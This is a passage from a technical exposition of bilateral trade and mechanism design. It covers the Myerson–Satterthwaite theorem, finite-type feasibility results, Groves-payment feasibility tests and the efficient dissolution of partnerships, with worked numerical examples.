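Myerson and Satterthwaite reach the same formula by a longer route, which also covers inefficient trade. Let $x(v,c)$ be the probability of trade at each pair of reports. Subtracting the rents from the gains leaves the mediator with an average surplus of

$$E\bigl[(\psi_B(v)-\psi_S(c))\,x(v,c)\bigr]-U_B(\underline v)-U_S(\bar c),$$

where

$$\psi_B(v)=v-\frac{1-G(v)}{g(v)},\qquad \psi_S(c)=c+\frac{F(c)}{f(c)},$$

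and $f$ and $g$ are the densities. Economists call $\psi_B$ the virtual value and $\psi_S$ the virtual cost. If the mediator sells a little more often to buyers with value $v$, it can charge them $v$ for each additional sale, but it must leave more rent to every buyer with a higher value. The fraction in $\psi_B$ measures this additional rent. The one in $\psi_S$ does the same for sellers with lower costs.

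In the uniform case, the virtual value is $2v-1$ and the virtual cost is $2c$. A trade between a buyer with value 0.6 and a seller with cost 0.4 creates a gain of 0.2, but it takes 0.6 from the mediator's budget once the rents of other types are included. For the mediator to avoid an average loss, value must exceed cost by at least $\tfrac12$ on average when trade takes place, but under efficient trade the average difference is only $\tfrac13$. The same requirement applies to every equilibrium of every voluntary bargaining game.

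Myerson and Satterthwaite also prove a converse. If $X_B$ does not fall with value, $X_S$ does not rise with cost, and the expectation above is at least zero, then there are payments that make the trading rule BIC and interim IR without a subsidy. A designer can therefore test a trading rule without searching for payments. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to any independent priors, including those with finitely many types.

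### Which premises matter

The proof assumes that the buyer's and seller's types are independent. It compares a lying buyer with an honest buyer of another type, and independence ensures that both have the same beliefs about the seller. If types are correlated, the two buyers' beliefs differ, and the mediator can exploit the difference. McAfee and Reny showed in 1992 that correlation can make efficient bargaining possible.

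In the trade where the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's cost is 0 or 2, suppose the profile $(3,0)$ has probability 0.7 and each of the other three has probability 0.1. If the types were independent, with the same probabilities for each value and cost, efficient trade would need a subsidy. But here a buyer with value 1 thinks the two costs are equally likely, while a buyer with value 3 assigns probability $\tfrac78$ to cost 0. The mediator can therefore attach a bet to the report of 1, in which the buyer pays an extra $\tfrac73$ if the seller reports 0 and receives $\tfrac73$ if the seller reports 2.

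An honest buyer with value 1 breaks even on this bet. A buyer with value 3 who claims 1 expects to lose 1.75 on it, which cancels what they would otherwise gain by lying. The mediator can therefore charge a buyer who honestly reports 3 the full 3. A similar bet for the seller lets the mediator keep the entire gain from trade, which is more than enough to fund efficient trade.

The bets satisfy interim IR but not ex post IR, since a buyer with value 1 pays $\tfrac{10}{3}$ for the object half the time. A buyer who could leave after hearing the seller's report would refuse to pay that price. Compte and Jehiel (2009) study this kind of veto and find that inefficiency persists with correlated types.

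The theorem assumes that the seller's possible costs and the buyer's possible values fill overlapping intervals without gaps. If every possible value exceeds every possible cost, any fixed price in between gives efficient trade. A fixed price can also work when the intervals overlap but have gaps. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trade is efficient only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, so a fixed price of 2 meets all four requirements.

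The theorem's premises hold once we spread a tiny probability over the rest of both intervals and give each likely type a little width. Efficient trade then requires a subsidy of about $\tfrac12$, which is roughly the entire gain from trade. Yet the price of 2 still captures almost all of that gain, because it misses only trades that involve a rare type. So although the theorem rules out perfect efficiency, the size of the required subsidy can be a poor guide to how much trade the agents lose without it.

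Kos and Messner (2008), in *Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers*, consider sets of types that mix intervals and gaps. They charge each type the highest expected payment consistent with truthful reporting and voluntary participation. An efficient mechanism that is BIC, interim IR and exactly balanced exists if and only if these payments produce an expected surplus.

The proof assumes that agents are risk neutral and that their values for the object do not depend on wealth. Payments then cannot change the total gain from trade, and the proof subtracts the agents' rents from that total. If either assumption fails, this subtraction no longer works, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade may be possible even with one buyer and one seller. The paper also cites earlier findings that efficient trade is possible with several buyers under some asymmetric priors, and that inefficiency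 vanishes as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

**Interim participation.** Suppose both agents in the uniform case sign a contract before learning their types. The buyer will pay the seller's cost and the seller will receive the buyer's value, which costs the mediator $\tfrac16$ on average. The mediator can cover this by charging each agent a fee of $\tfrac1{12}$. Each agent expects to gain $\tfrac16$ before the fee, so both are willing to sign. But a buyer who already knows their value $v$ expects to gain only $v^2/2$ before the fee, and would refuse if $v$ were below about 0.41.

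According to *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade*, replacing interim individual rationality with the stronger ex post requirement generally causes no further loss of efficiency.

The theorem also depends on who owns the object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who share ownership can often reach an efficient outcome. Suppose two partners each own half of an object and have independent uniform values for the whole. Giving it to the partner with the higher value creates an average gain of $\tfrac16$, the same as in the trade between buyer and seller. However, a partner with value $v$ has an outside option of $v/2$ and receives the object with probability $v$.

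A partner with value $\tfrac12$ gains least, and the others need a rent of $(v-\tfrac12)^2/2$. This averages $\tfrac1{24}$ per partner, so $\tfrac1{12}$ is left over. Partners with low values mostly sell and those with high values mostly buy, so exaggerating in the same direction does not benefit every type. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies negotiations over several assets, such as patent portfolios.

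**No outside subsidy.** In the uniform case, an outsider can make trade efficient by contributing $\tfrac16$ on average. This would raise the average gain by only about 0.026 over the equilibrium in which trade requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least a quarter. The subsidy is a transfer rather than a loss, but an outsider would have little reason to pay that much for such a small improvement.

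A broker who wants to make money has the opposite effect. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the most profitable voluntary mechanism lets the agents trade only if value exceeds cost by at least a half. The broker offers the buyer the object for $c+\tfrac12$ and the seller a payment of $v-\tfrac12$. The broker then earns $\tfrac1{24}$ on average, and trade creates only half the gain of efficient trade.

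### Why finitely many types leave room

With finitely many types, the rents can be smaller. Let the buyer's values be $v_1,v_2,\dots$ and the seller's costs $c_1,c_2,\dots$, both in increasing order. Manea and Maskin show in *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* that the designer only has to rule out lies between neighbouring types. A buyer with value $v_{j+1}$ who claims $v_j$ gains $v_{j+1}-v_j$ more than a buyer whose value is $v_j$, whenever the lower type trades. Between $v_j$ and $v_{j+1}$, the rent therefore grows at a rate equal to the lower type's trading probability. If types filled the gap, the rate at each value would be that type's own trading probability, which is usually higher.

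The virtual values become

$$\psi_B(v_j)=v_j-(v_{j+1}-v_j)\frac{\Pr(v>v_j)}{\Pr(v=v_j)},\qquad
\psi_S(c_i)=c_i+(c_i-c_{i-1})\frac{\Pr(c<c_i)}{\Pr(c=c_i)},$$

with no correction for the highest value or the lowest cost. Efficient trade is possible if and only if the expectation of $\psi_B-\psi_S$ over the efficient trades is at least zero. For the trade with values 1 and 3 and costs 0 and 2, this expectation is the familiar $q+r-3qr$.

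Matsuo (1989), in *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms for bilateral trading*, settled the case of two types on each side. Let the types satisfy $c_1<v_1<c_2<v_2$, and let $q$ be the probability of the higher value and $r$ that of the lower cost. The expectation is at least zero when

$$(1-q)\,r\,(v_1-c_1)+q\,(1-r)\,(v_2-c_2)\ \ge\ qr\,(c_2-v_1).$$

The left side is the average gain from the two trades in which one agent is less eager. When both are eager, at $(v_2,c_1)$, their combined rents exceed the gain from trade by $c_2-v_1$, the difference between the cost and value of the two types that should not trade with each other.

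Eilat and Paunzer (2008), in *Optimal Bilateral Trade of Multiple Objects*, give an example where this difference is large. The buyer's value is 1 or 12 and the seller's cost is 0 or 11, all equally likely. Efficient trade creates an average gain of $(12+1+1)/4=3.5$. A buyer with value 12 could pose as one with value 1 and gain 11 half the time, so it needs a rent of 5.5. A seller with cost 0 needs the same rent because it could pose as one with cost 11. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the rents average 5.5 in total, which exceeds the gain from trade by 2.

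In an example from Manea and Maskin, the buyer's value is 1 or 4 and the seller's cost is $s$ or 3, again with equal probabilities. The condition reduces to $-s/4\ge 0$, so efficient trade is possible if the low cost $s$ is 0 and impossible if it is even slightly higher, although the subsidy needed would then be tiny.

Kos and Messner report that Kos and Manea (2009) extended Matsuo's result to any finite sets of types. Flesch and colleagues add that, for any such sets, some priors that put positive probability on every type allow efficient trade. One can construct such priors by making each higher value far rarer than the one below it, and each lower cost far rarer than the one above it. The corrections in the virtual values then become negligible and every efficient trade brings in money, but the agents rarely have gains from trade.

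With a fixed family of priors, adding types usually makes efficiency impossible. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, find that efficiency is achievable only when there are few different valuations, with a limit that depends on the prior.

### How often efficient trade is possible with more types

Othman and Sandholm measured this limit by solving linear programs. They gave the buyer and the seller $k$ possible types each and spaced them alternately between 0 and 1, so that no value equalled a cost. For each prior, they fixed the efficient trades and searched for $2k^2$ payments that satisfied BIC and interim IR without a deficit at any report. They minimised the money left with the mediator. In some feasible cases, the mediator had to keep money because the program did not allow payments to the buyer or charges to the seller.

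They drew priors in five ways:

- The uniform prior started from uniform distributions between 0 and 1, then rounded values down and costs up to the nearest permitted type.
- Arbitrary priors gave every type an independent random weight and scaled the weights to sum to one.
- Independent normal priors used bell curves with standard deviation 0.25 and a separate random mean for each agent, rounded in the same way.
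- Identical normal priors gave both agents the same random mean.
- Opposite normal priors gave the buyer a random mean $m$ and the seller $1-m$.

The uniform prior involves no random draw. For each of the other priors, they tested 5,000 instances at every $k$ from 3 to 10. Below are some of the shares of instances in which efficient trade was possible.

| Types per agent | Arbitrary | Independent normal | Identical normal | Opposite normal |
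|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 87.4% | 100% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 25.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 58.0% | 80.1% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31.7% | 14.1% | 33.7% |

Under the uniform prior, efficient trade was possible only with fewer than five types per agent.

Othman and Sandholm point out that many of the feasible instances with normal priors offered little chance of trade. This is clearest with opposite means, where the buyer's mean is below the seller's in about half of the instances, and in those the agents seldom have anything to gain from trade. Because the share of feasible instances counts each instance equally, it overstates how often efficient trade is possible when the agents could gain from it.

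They then let the mediator subsidise the agents and minimised the average subsidy, again with 5,000 instances for each random scheme.

| Types per agent | Uniform | Arbitrary | Independent normal | Identical normal | Opposite normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.046 | 0.150 |
| 15 | 0.105 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.074 | 0.191 |
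| 20 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.203 |

The negative entry means the mediator could make a small profit on average. Subsidies were largest with opposite means, because trade is likely and rents are high in the instances where the buyer's mean is much higher than the seller's.

For the uniform prior, the virtual values give the subsidy exactly:

$$\frac{\tfrac23(k-2)(k-3)(2k-5)-(2k-3)}{(2k-1)^3}.$$

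This is negative for three or four types and positive from five onwards, which matches the program's results. With 100 types per agent it is 0.157, and it approaches the continuous value of $\tfrac16$ as $k$ grows. So rounding prices to the nearest cent does not avoid the theorem in practice.

The subsidies, which Othman and Sandholm call generally small, are small compared with the range of possible values but not compared with the gains from trade. Under the uniform prior, the subsidy is 21% of the average gain with five types, 65% with ten and 84% with twenty.

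### The version for dominant strategies

All of these possibilities depend on averaging. In *Learning Efficient Truthful Mechanisms for Trading Networks*, Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash (2023) study a single trade with finitely many types. They prove that no efficient mechanism can be DSIC and ex post IR while avoiding a deficit at every report if trade would reduce total value for some pair of types and every type of each agent would create value by trading with at least one type of the other.

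Five constraints ruled out a mechanism in the two-by-two trade. The proof applies the same constraints to each agent's lowest and highest types. When the buyer has the highest value and the seller has the lowest cost, the buyer pays at most the buyer's lowest value and the seller receives at least the seller's highest cost. The seller's highest cost exceeds the buyer's lowest value by the first condition, so the mediator loses at least the difference.

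As in the two-by-two trade, the result does not depend on the prior. But it does not cover BIC, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is stronger in this respect.

Osogami and colleagues call a trade trivial if either condition fails. If the first fails, the agents should always trade and a fixed price works. If the second fails, some type should never trade, and they argue that an agent of that type does not belong in the network. But buyers who value an object at less than any seller's cost are common in real markets, so this case is worth examining further.

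A designer can set aside the types that should never trade and check whether all remaining pairs should trade. If they should, a fixed price between the highest remaining cost and the lowest remaining value is efficient, and the excluded types have no reason to accept it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's example is such a case, with a price of 2. If some remaining pair should not trade, the impossibility result applies. Efficient trade under these strict requirements is therefore possible only when a single fixed price can achieve it.

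The difference between DSIC and BIC is large on Othman and Sandholm's grids. With three types per agent, setting aside the buyer with value 0 and the seller with the highest cost leaves buyer values of 0.4 and 0.8 and seller costs of 0.2 and 0.6. The buyer at 0.4 and the seller at 0.6 should not trade, so no efficient mechanism satisfies DSIC, ex post IR and the budget at every report. With BIC and interim IR instead, 97.4% of the arbitrary priors on the same grid allowed one.

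## When all four requirements can be met in expectation

If a mechanism must be DSIC and ex post IR and never run a deficit, efficient trade is possible only where a fixed price would achieve it. A mediator that runs many trades may accept a weaker guarantee, with efficiency and DSIC at every profile but voluntary participation and budget balance only on average. Osogami and colleagues show that with Groves payments and independent types, whether this is possible depends on a single inequality. The inequality applies to any number of agents and any finite set of decisions, so it covers auctions, public projects and networks of firms as well as single trades.

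### A program over the pivot terms

With a fixed efficient decision rule and Groves payments, the mechanism is efficient and DSIC for any choice of pivot terms, so the linear program needs no decision probabilities or honesty constraints. Its only variables are the pivot terms $h_i(t_{-i})$, one for each agent and each combination of the others' reports.

An honest agent's utility is $W(t)-h_i(t_{-i})$, where $W(t)$ is the total value of the efficient decision. Osogami and colleagues require the average of this utility, once the agent knows its type, to reach a floor $\theta_i(t_i)$ that can differ from type to type. They also set a target $\rho$ for the mediator's average revenue. Groves payments sum to $\sum_i h_i-(n-1)W$, so the program is

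$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_i E[h_i(t_{-i})]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & E[W(t)\mid t_i]-E[h_i(t_{-i})\mid t_i]\ \ge\ \theta_i(t_i) && \text{for all } i,t_i\\
& \sum_i E[h_i(t_{-i})]-(n-1)\,E[W(t)]\ \ge\ \rho .
\end{aligned}
$$

When all floors and the target are zero, the constraints are interim IR and weak budget balance on average. Osogami and colleagues solved that case numerically in a 2023 paper on trading networks. Being able to adjust these values makes the program more useful, because a floor can equal the value of what an agent already owns, or exceed it to attract participants. A positive target $\rho$ can pay for running the platform, and a negative one represents a subsidy.

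The program minimises revenue because the mediator is not supposed to make a profit. Lowering a pivot term only raises an agent's utility, so it never violates a floor. If some pivot terms satisfy all the constraints and yield average revenue above $\rho$, the mediator can lower them until average revenue is exactly $\rho$. So whenever weak budget balance can be achieved on average, strong budget balance can be too.

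Suppose two sisters each own half of a house. Each values the whole house at 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of the other. The efficient decision gives the house to the sister who values it more, so $W$ is 1 if both values are 1 and 3 otherwise, and averages 2.5. A sister with value 1 expects $W$ to be 2 on average, while one with value 3 knows it will be 3. Each sister's floor is the value of her half share, which is 0.5 or 1.5 depending on her type. The program has four variables, since each sister's pivot term can depend on whether the other reports 1 or 3. It has five constraints, one for each type of each sister and one for revenue.

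### The feasibility test

Let

$$\kappa_i=\min_{t_i\in T_i}\bigl\{E[W(t)\mid t_i]-\theta_i(t_i)\bigr\}.$$

This is the largest fixed charge that agent $i$ can bear without any of its types expecting to fall below its floor. The test is

$$\sum_i\kappa_i\ \ge\ (n-1)\,E[W(t)]+\rho .$$

The right-hand side is the amount the mediator needs, and the left-hand side is the most it can raise through fixed charges. Before these charges, Groves payments give every agent the total value the decision creates, so the agents together receive $n$ times that value. The decision itself supplies this value only once, so the mediator must cover the other $n-1$ multiples, plus its revenue target.

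If the test holds, the mediator can set each pivot term to $\kappa_i$ regardless of what the others report. Every type then gets at least its floor, because $\kappa_i$ is the minimum over types. Average revenue is $\sum_i\kappa_i-(n-1)E[W]$, which is at least $\rho$ by assumption. This holds for any prior, even if types are correlated.

To show that the test is also necessary, suppose the types are independent and some pivot terms satisfy the program. An agent's type then carries no information about the others' reports, so $E[h_i\mid t_i]$ is the same number, $E[h_i]$, for every type. The participation constraint of the type that attains the minimum therefore becomes $E[h_i]\le\kappa_i$. Summing over agents and using the revenue constraint gives

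$$(n-1)\,E[W]+\rho\ \le\ \sum_i E[h_i]\ \le\ \sum_i\kappa_i ,$$

which is the test. If the test fails, these steps form a dual certificate, with weight 1 on the revenue constraint and on one participation constraint for each agent. With correlated types, a pivot term can have a different average for each type, and the program may have a solution even when the test fails.

For each sister, $\kappa_i$ is the smaller of $2-0.5$ and $3-1.5$, both of which equal 1.5. The two charges add up to 3, and the mediator needs 2.5, so the test holds with 0.5 to spare.

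The closed form also makes the solution far smaller. For eight agents with eight types each, the program has 65 constraints and nearly 17 million variables, but the mediator needs to store only eight constants. Calculating these constants exactly still requires the efficient total at all $8^8$ profiles, so for larger problems Osogami and colleagues estimate them by sampling.

### Sharing a surplus or a shortfall

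Write $S$ for the left-hand side of the test minus the right-hand side. When $S$ is not negative, the constant pivot terms that solve the program are

$$h_i=\kappa_i-\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i=S .$$

Each $\delta_i$ is the average gain above the floor for agent $i$'s weakest type, and the agent's other types gain at least as much. The designer can divide $S$ in any way, so efficiency does not determine who benefits. With independent types, the designer can also replace a constant pivot term with any function of the others' reports that has the same average, and the same constraints still hold.

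If the sisters share the surplus of 0.5 equally, each pivot term is 1.25. The sister who gets the house pays 1.25, and the other receives the winner's value minus 1.25. Each sister, whatever her type, expects to gain 0.25 compared with keeping her half share. The mediator could instead keep the 0.5 as revenue.

Now suppose one sister owns the whole house. Her floor is 1 or 3, so her $\kappa$ is the smaller of $2-1$ and $3-3$, which is 0. The other sister's floor is 0 and her $\kappa$ is 2. The total of 2 is 0.5 less than the mediator needs, so no Groves payments meet all the requirements. The mediator can still keep efficiency and DSIC if it gives up one of the other two requirements.

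To keep participation voluntary, the mechanism can charge each agent $\kappa_i$ and accept an average loss of $|S|$, here 0.5. This is the same as lowering the revenue target until the test just holds. To balance the budget instead, it can add $|S|/n$ to each charge. An owner who values the house at 3 and a non-owner who values it at 1 then each expect to lose 0.25 by taking part. The other two types still expect to gain 0.75 each.

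Osogami and colleagues also show how to lower the floors so that the test always holds. When staying out is worth zero, they compare each type's expected total with $\tfrac{n-1}{n}E[W]$, an equal share of what the mediator must raise. A type whose expected total is at least that much keeps a floor of zero. Any other type's floor is below zero by the amount of its shortfall, which caps its expected loss. This approach needs a way to make those types take part, such as a contract that the agents sign before they learn their types.

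Osogami and colleagues tried these fallbacks in a simulated market with eight agents, each of whom could buy or sell one unit depending on their type. Each agent had eight equally likely types, drawn from the whole numbers between −8 and 8, with negative numbers for sellers' costs. The test failed here. When the mediator kept participation voluntary, it lost money on average in all ten random markets. Some types expected to lose by taking part when it balanced the budget instead. So having more traders does not guarantee that the test holds, at least at this scale.

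### Two partners with unequal shares

To find how much one person can own before the test fails, suppose two partners own shares $a$ and $1-a$ of an object, and their values for the whole are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The object again goes to the partner with the higher value, so $E[W]=\tfrac23$. The test still applies even though these types form an interval rather than a finite set, because its proof uses only averages and a minimum.

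Take the partner with share $a$, and suppose this partner's value is $t$. With probability $t$ the other value is lower and the total is $t$. Otherwise the total is the other partner's value, which contributes $\int_t^1u\,du$ to the average. The expected total is therefore

$$E[W\mid t]=t^2+\frac{1-t^2}{2}=\frac{1+t^2}{2}.$$

The floor is $at$, the value of the share the partner already owns. The difference, $(1+t^2)/2-at$, is smallest at $t=a$, where it equals $(1-a^2)/2$. Replacing $a$ with $1-a$ gives the other partner's charge, and the test becomes

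$$\frac{1-a^2}{2}+\frac{1-(1-a)^2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac23 .$$

The surplus simplifies to

$$S=a(1-a)-\tfrac16 ,$$

so the test holds when $a$ lies between $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}\approx0.211$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2\sqrt3}\approx0.789$.

| Larger share | Charge to larger owner | Charge to smaller owner | Sum | Surplus over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 0.255 | 0.455 | 0.710 | 0.043 |
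| 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.480 | 0.660 | −0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.495 | 0.590 | −0.077 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.167 |

With a single owner, the partners are a seller and a buyer, and the shortfall of $\tfrac16$ is the subsidy needed in the uniform case of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) explain in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* why the weakest type is the one with $t=a$. A partner with value $t$ wins with probability $t$, so a partner of this type expects to end up with the same share of the object they started with. On average they neither buy nor sell, so they have nothing to gain by overstating or understating their value.

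### Partnerships with more members

The same calculation works for $n$ partners with shares $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and independent uniform values. A partner with share $s$ has the weakest type at $t=s^{1/(n-1)}$, since a value of $t$ wins with probability $t^{n-1}$. Adding up the charges turns the test into

$$\sum_i s_i^{\,n/(n-1)}\ \le\ \frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is the condition that Cramton and colleagues derive. They start from somewhat different requirements, asking only for BIC but insisting that payments sum to zero at every report.

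Cramton and colleagues prove that all four requirements can be met in expectation when everyone owns an equal share and values are drawn from the same distribution, provided it has a positive continuous density. The requirements can't all be met when there is a single owner, however many potential buyers there are. If values are uniform, the shortfall with a single owner is $\tfrac{n-1}{n(n+1)}$, which is $\tfrac16$ with two or three people and about 0.08 with ten.

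If every division of the shares is equally likely, 58% of two-person partnerships pass the test, as do 93% of those with four members and 99% of those with six. But adding someone without a share can make a partnership fail. Two partners with shares of 75% and 25% pass on their own. If a third person who owns nothing might also value the object most, the sum on the left is about 0.775, which exceeds the limit of 0.75, so the group fails. The partners now have to sell to the newcomer when the newcomer values the object most, and more of the possible trades resemble those between a buyer and a seller.

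Such outsiders matter less when ownership is spread among more partners. With two equal owners and two outsiders, the sum is about 0.794, just under the limit of 0.8, so efficiency is possible. Cramton and colleagues prove that any partnership meets the condition if it is replicated enough times, which adds partners and shrinks their shares proportionally.

They had in mind the US Federal Communications Commission's proposal in the 1980s to give out licences for mobile telephone networks by lottery. Before the draw, each of $n$ applicants in effect owned a share of $1/n$, and together the applicants could have assigned the licence efficiently. After the draw, one applicant owned the whole licence, and no voluntary resale mechanism could guarantee efficiency without a subsidy. A lottery followed by free trade is therefore a poor substitute for agreeing on the allocation beforehand.

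Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game that dissolves any partnership for which all four requirements can be met in expectation. The highest bidder gets the object, and every bidder pays their bid, split equally among the others. With two partners whose values are uniform on $[0, 1]$, a partner with value $v$ bids $v^2/2$ in equilibrium. Partners with values of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore bid 0.405 and 0.045, and the first gets the object for a net payment of 0.36.

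When shares are unequal, the large owner receives a side payment before the bidding. If that owner holds 70%, the payment is 0.1. Each partner's weakest type then expects to gain about 0.022, the same as under constant pivot terms that divide the surplus equally.

The size of the side payment depends on the prior, which the partners may know better than the mediator. A simpler auction doesn't need the prior. In one version, two partners submit bids, and the higher bidder takes the object and pays the other partner half of the winning bid. This dissolves an equal partnership efficiently for any common distribution of values, but the rules don't depend on the partners' shares, so large owners refuse to take part. The table shows the largest share that any partner can have in the uniform case.

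| Number of partners | Best mechanism | Simple auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 82% | 5.54% |
| 200 | 88% | 0.511% |

Many partnership agreements contain a different rule, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues point out that this rule is inefficient. The first partner generally names a price that differs from their own value, and if the other partner's value lies between that price and the first partner's value, the object goes to the partner who values it less.

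This assumes that each partner knows what the object is worth to them. If one partner's information also affects the object's value to the other, as when only one of them has run the business, unequal shares are no longer the main obstacle. Moldovanu finds in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that differences in what the partners know then play a major role.

### Earlier versions of the test

Economists found the main idea of the test decades before Osogami and colleagues. Makowski and Mezzetti (1994), in *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms*, proved that a designer can achieve the first best exactly when the "non-distortionary charges" it can impose on agents cover the deficit from giving each agent the total gains from trade. When the revenue target is zero, the charges correspond to the sum of the $\kappa_i$, and the deficit corresponds to $(n-1)E[W]$. Kosenok and Severinov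 (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, describe the charges as fees for taking part.

*Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) extended the result to types made up of many numbers, such as a bidder's values for every package in an auction. It uses the weakest-type rule, but chooses each agent's weakest type by its average gain from taking part rather than separately at each profile, and calls it the "most reluctant" type. When each agent's set of types is convex and types are independent, this mechanism collects at least as much on average from every type of every agent as any other efficient mechanism that is BIC and interim IR. Efficiency without a subsidy is therefore possible exactly when this mechanism runs a surplus on average.

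Krishna and Perry's pivot terms vary with the others' reports, but when types are independent, the averages of these terms equal $\kappa_i$. The test is therefore the same, although the payments at particular reports differ. They use this test to explain why some kinds of problem are much easier than others.

In the easiest case, nobody owns the goods at the start, as when a company divides equipment among its departments. Staying out is worth zero, and each agent's weakest type values every decision at zero. That type adds nothing to the total, so $\kappa_i$ is the average of the best total the other agents could reach alone. This is at least as much as the others get from the decision that is efficient for everyone. The sum of the $\kappa_i$ is therefore at least $(n-1)E[W]$, so the test always holds.

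The four requirements are much harder to meet for public projects. Suppose three households consider a well that costs 9, and any of them might have no use for it. When the well is built, a Groves mechanism with the largest charges that keep participation voluntary makes each household pay only the amount, if any, by which the others' values fall short of the cost. If each household values the well at 4, each pays 1 and the town has to find the remaining 6. If each values it at 5, any two households' values cover the cost, so nobody pays anything.

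Krishna and Perry show that such a mechanism always runs a deficit on average if there is any chance that the project is strictly worthwhile. Kosenok and Severinov report Mailath and Postlewaite's finding that, under any feasible mechanism, the probability of providing the public good goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion by a different approach. Once an agent knows its type, any efficient BIC mechanism gives it the same expected utility as some Groves mechanism. As Williams notes, a designer who wants further properties can therefore search only among Groves mechanisms. He used this result to extend the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to markets with many traders.

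Osogami and colleagues add the linear program for finite types, the adjustable floors and revenue target, and an explicit set of solutions. Their constants remain optimal for correlated types if the test holds.

### When the test fails but a mechanism exists

Osogami and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary when payments take the Groves form. If the type sets are convex, Krishna and Perry's theorem extends this result to other payments. If there are finitely many types, or gaps between types, other payments may still meet all four requirements when the condition fails.

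The bridge from Conitzer's thesis is an example. Agent 1's value is high with probability 0.6 and agent 2's with probability 0.4. The efficient decision produces a net gain of 15 when both values are high, 6 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The expected net gain is $0.4\times6=2.4$ if agent 1's value is low and $0.6\times6=3.6$ if agent 2's is low. These two amounts are the charges. They add up to 6, which is 0.72 less than the overall expected net gain of 6.72, so the test fails. The solver's BIC mechanism still achieves the full 6.72.

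Krishna and Perry give an example of a two-bidder auction. The first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 3, and the second's is uniform over the same range excluding values between 1 and 2. The auctioneer can run a second-price auction and charge the second bidder an extra $\tfrac16$ for reporting a value of 2 or more. The auction remains efficient, BIC and voluntary, and it earns more than any voluntary Groves mechanism.

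### What can happen at a single report

Even when the test holds, an agent can lose by taking part. If the two sisters with equal shares of the house both value it at 1, and the pivot terms are 1.25, one of them pays 1.25 for a house worth 1 to her, and the other pays 0.25 and gets nothing. Each would have been better off keeping her half. The mediator collects 1.5 from them but loses 0.5 at each of the other three profiles. For agents that take part many times, Osogami and colleagues suggest setting positive floors to make an overall loss unlikely.

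Ex post participation is a much stronger requirement for partners. Makowski and Mezzetti also characterise the efficient, DSIC and ex post IR mechanisms that balance the budget on average. For the two partners with uniform values, such a mechanism can do no better than the standard rule for trade. Under that rule, each partner buys or sells at the other's reported value, and the mediator covers the difference.

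If the partner with share $a$ has the higher value, that partner buys the remaining $1-a$, and otherwise sells $a$. The values differ by $\tfrac13$ on average and each partner is equally likely to have the higher one, so the average deficit is $\tfrac12(1-a)\tfrac13+\tfrac12a\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, whatever the value of $a$. Under these stricter terms, equal ownership is therefore no better than single ownership. Joint ownership helps only if partners accept losses at some reports in return for gains at others.

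The averages also depend on the mediator having the right prior. If the prior is wrong, the mechanism is still truthful and efficient, but it may no longer be voluntary or budget-balanced. With equal shares and values uniform between 0 and 1, the mediator can set both pivot terms to $\tfrac13$ and collect $\tfrac23$ minus the higher value, which is zero on average. If the values are actually uniform between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the higher value averages $\tfrac56$, and the mediator loses $\tfrac16$ on average.

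## From balance on average to balance at every report

When two sisters with equal shares of a house use Groves payments with pivot terms of 1.25, the mediator collects 1.5 if both value the house at 1 and pays out 0.5 at every other profile. The budget balances on average, but the mediator needs a reserve. The sisters can avoid the need for a reserve by accepting BIC instead of DSIC. When types are independent and the mechanism only has to be BIC and interim IR, balancing the budget at every report is no harder than balancing it on average.

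### Passing the imbalance to the agents

Under BIC and interim IR, an agent cares only about its average payment for each report it could make. If types are independent, this average doesn't depend on the agent's true type, so the mediator can switch to any other payments with the same averages. Bergemann and colleagues use this freedom to make each agent's payment depend only on its own report.

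With two agents, the mediator can use it to balance the budget. Suppose the first agent pays $P(b)$ on average after reporting $b$, the second receives $R(s)$ on average after reporting $s$, and $P$ and $R$ have the same mean. Now let the first agent pay the second

$$P(b)+R(s)-E[P].$$

One agent pays the other, so the budget balances at every report. The first agent does not know $s$, but $R(s)$ averages $E[P]$, so the agent still expects to pay $P(b)$. Similarly, the second agent still expects to receive $R(s)$. Every report, honest or not, gives every type the same expected utility as before, so BIC and interim IR still hold.

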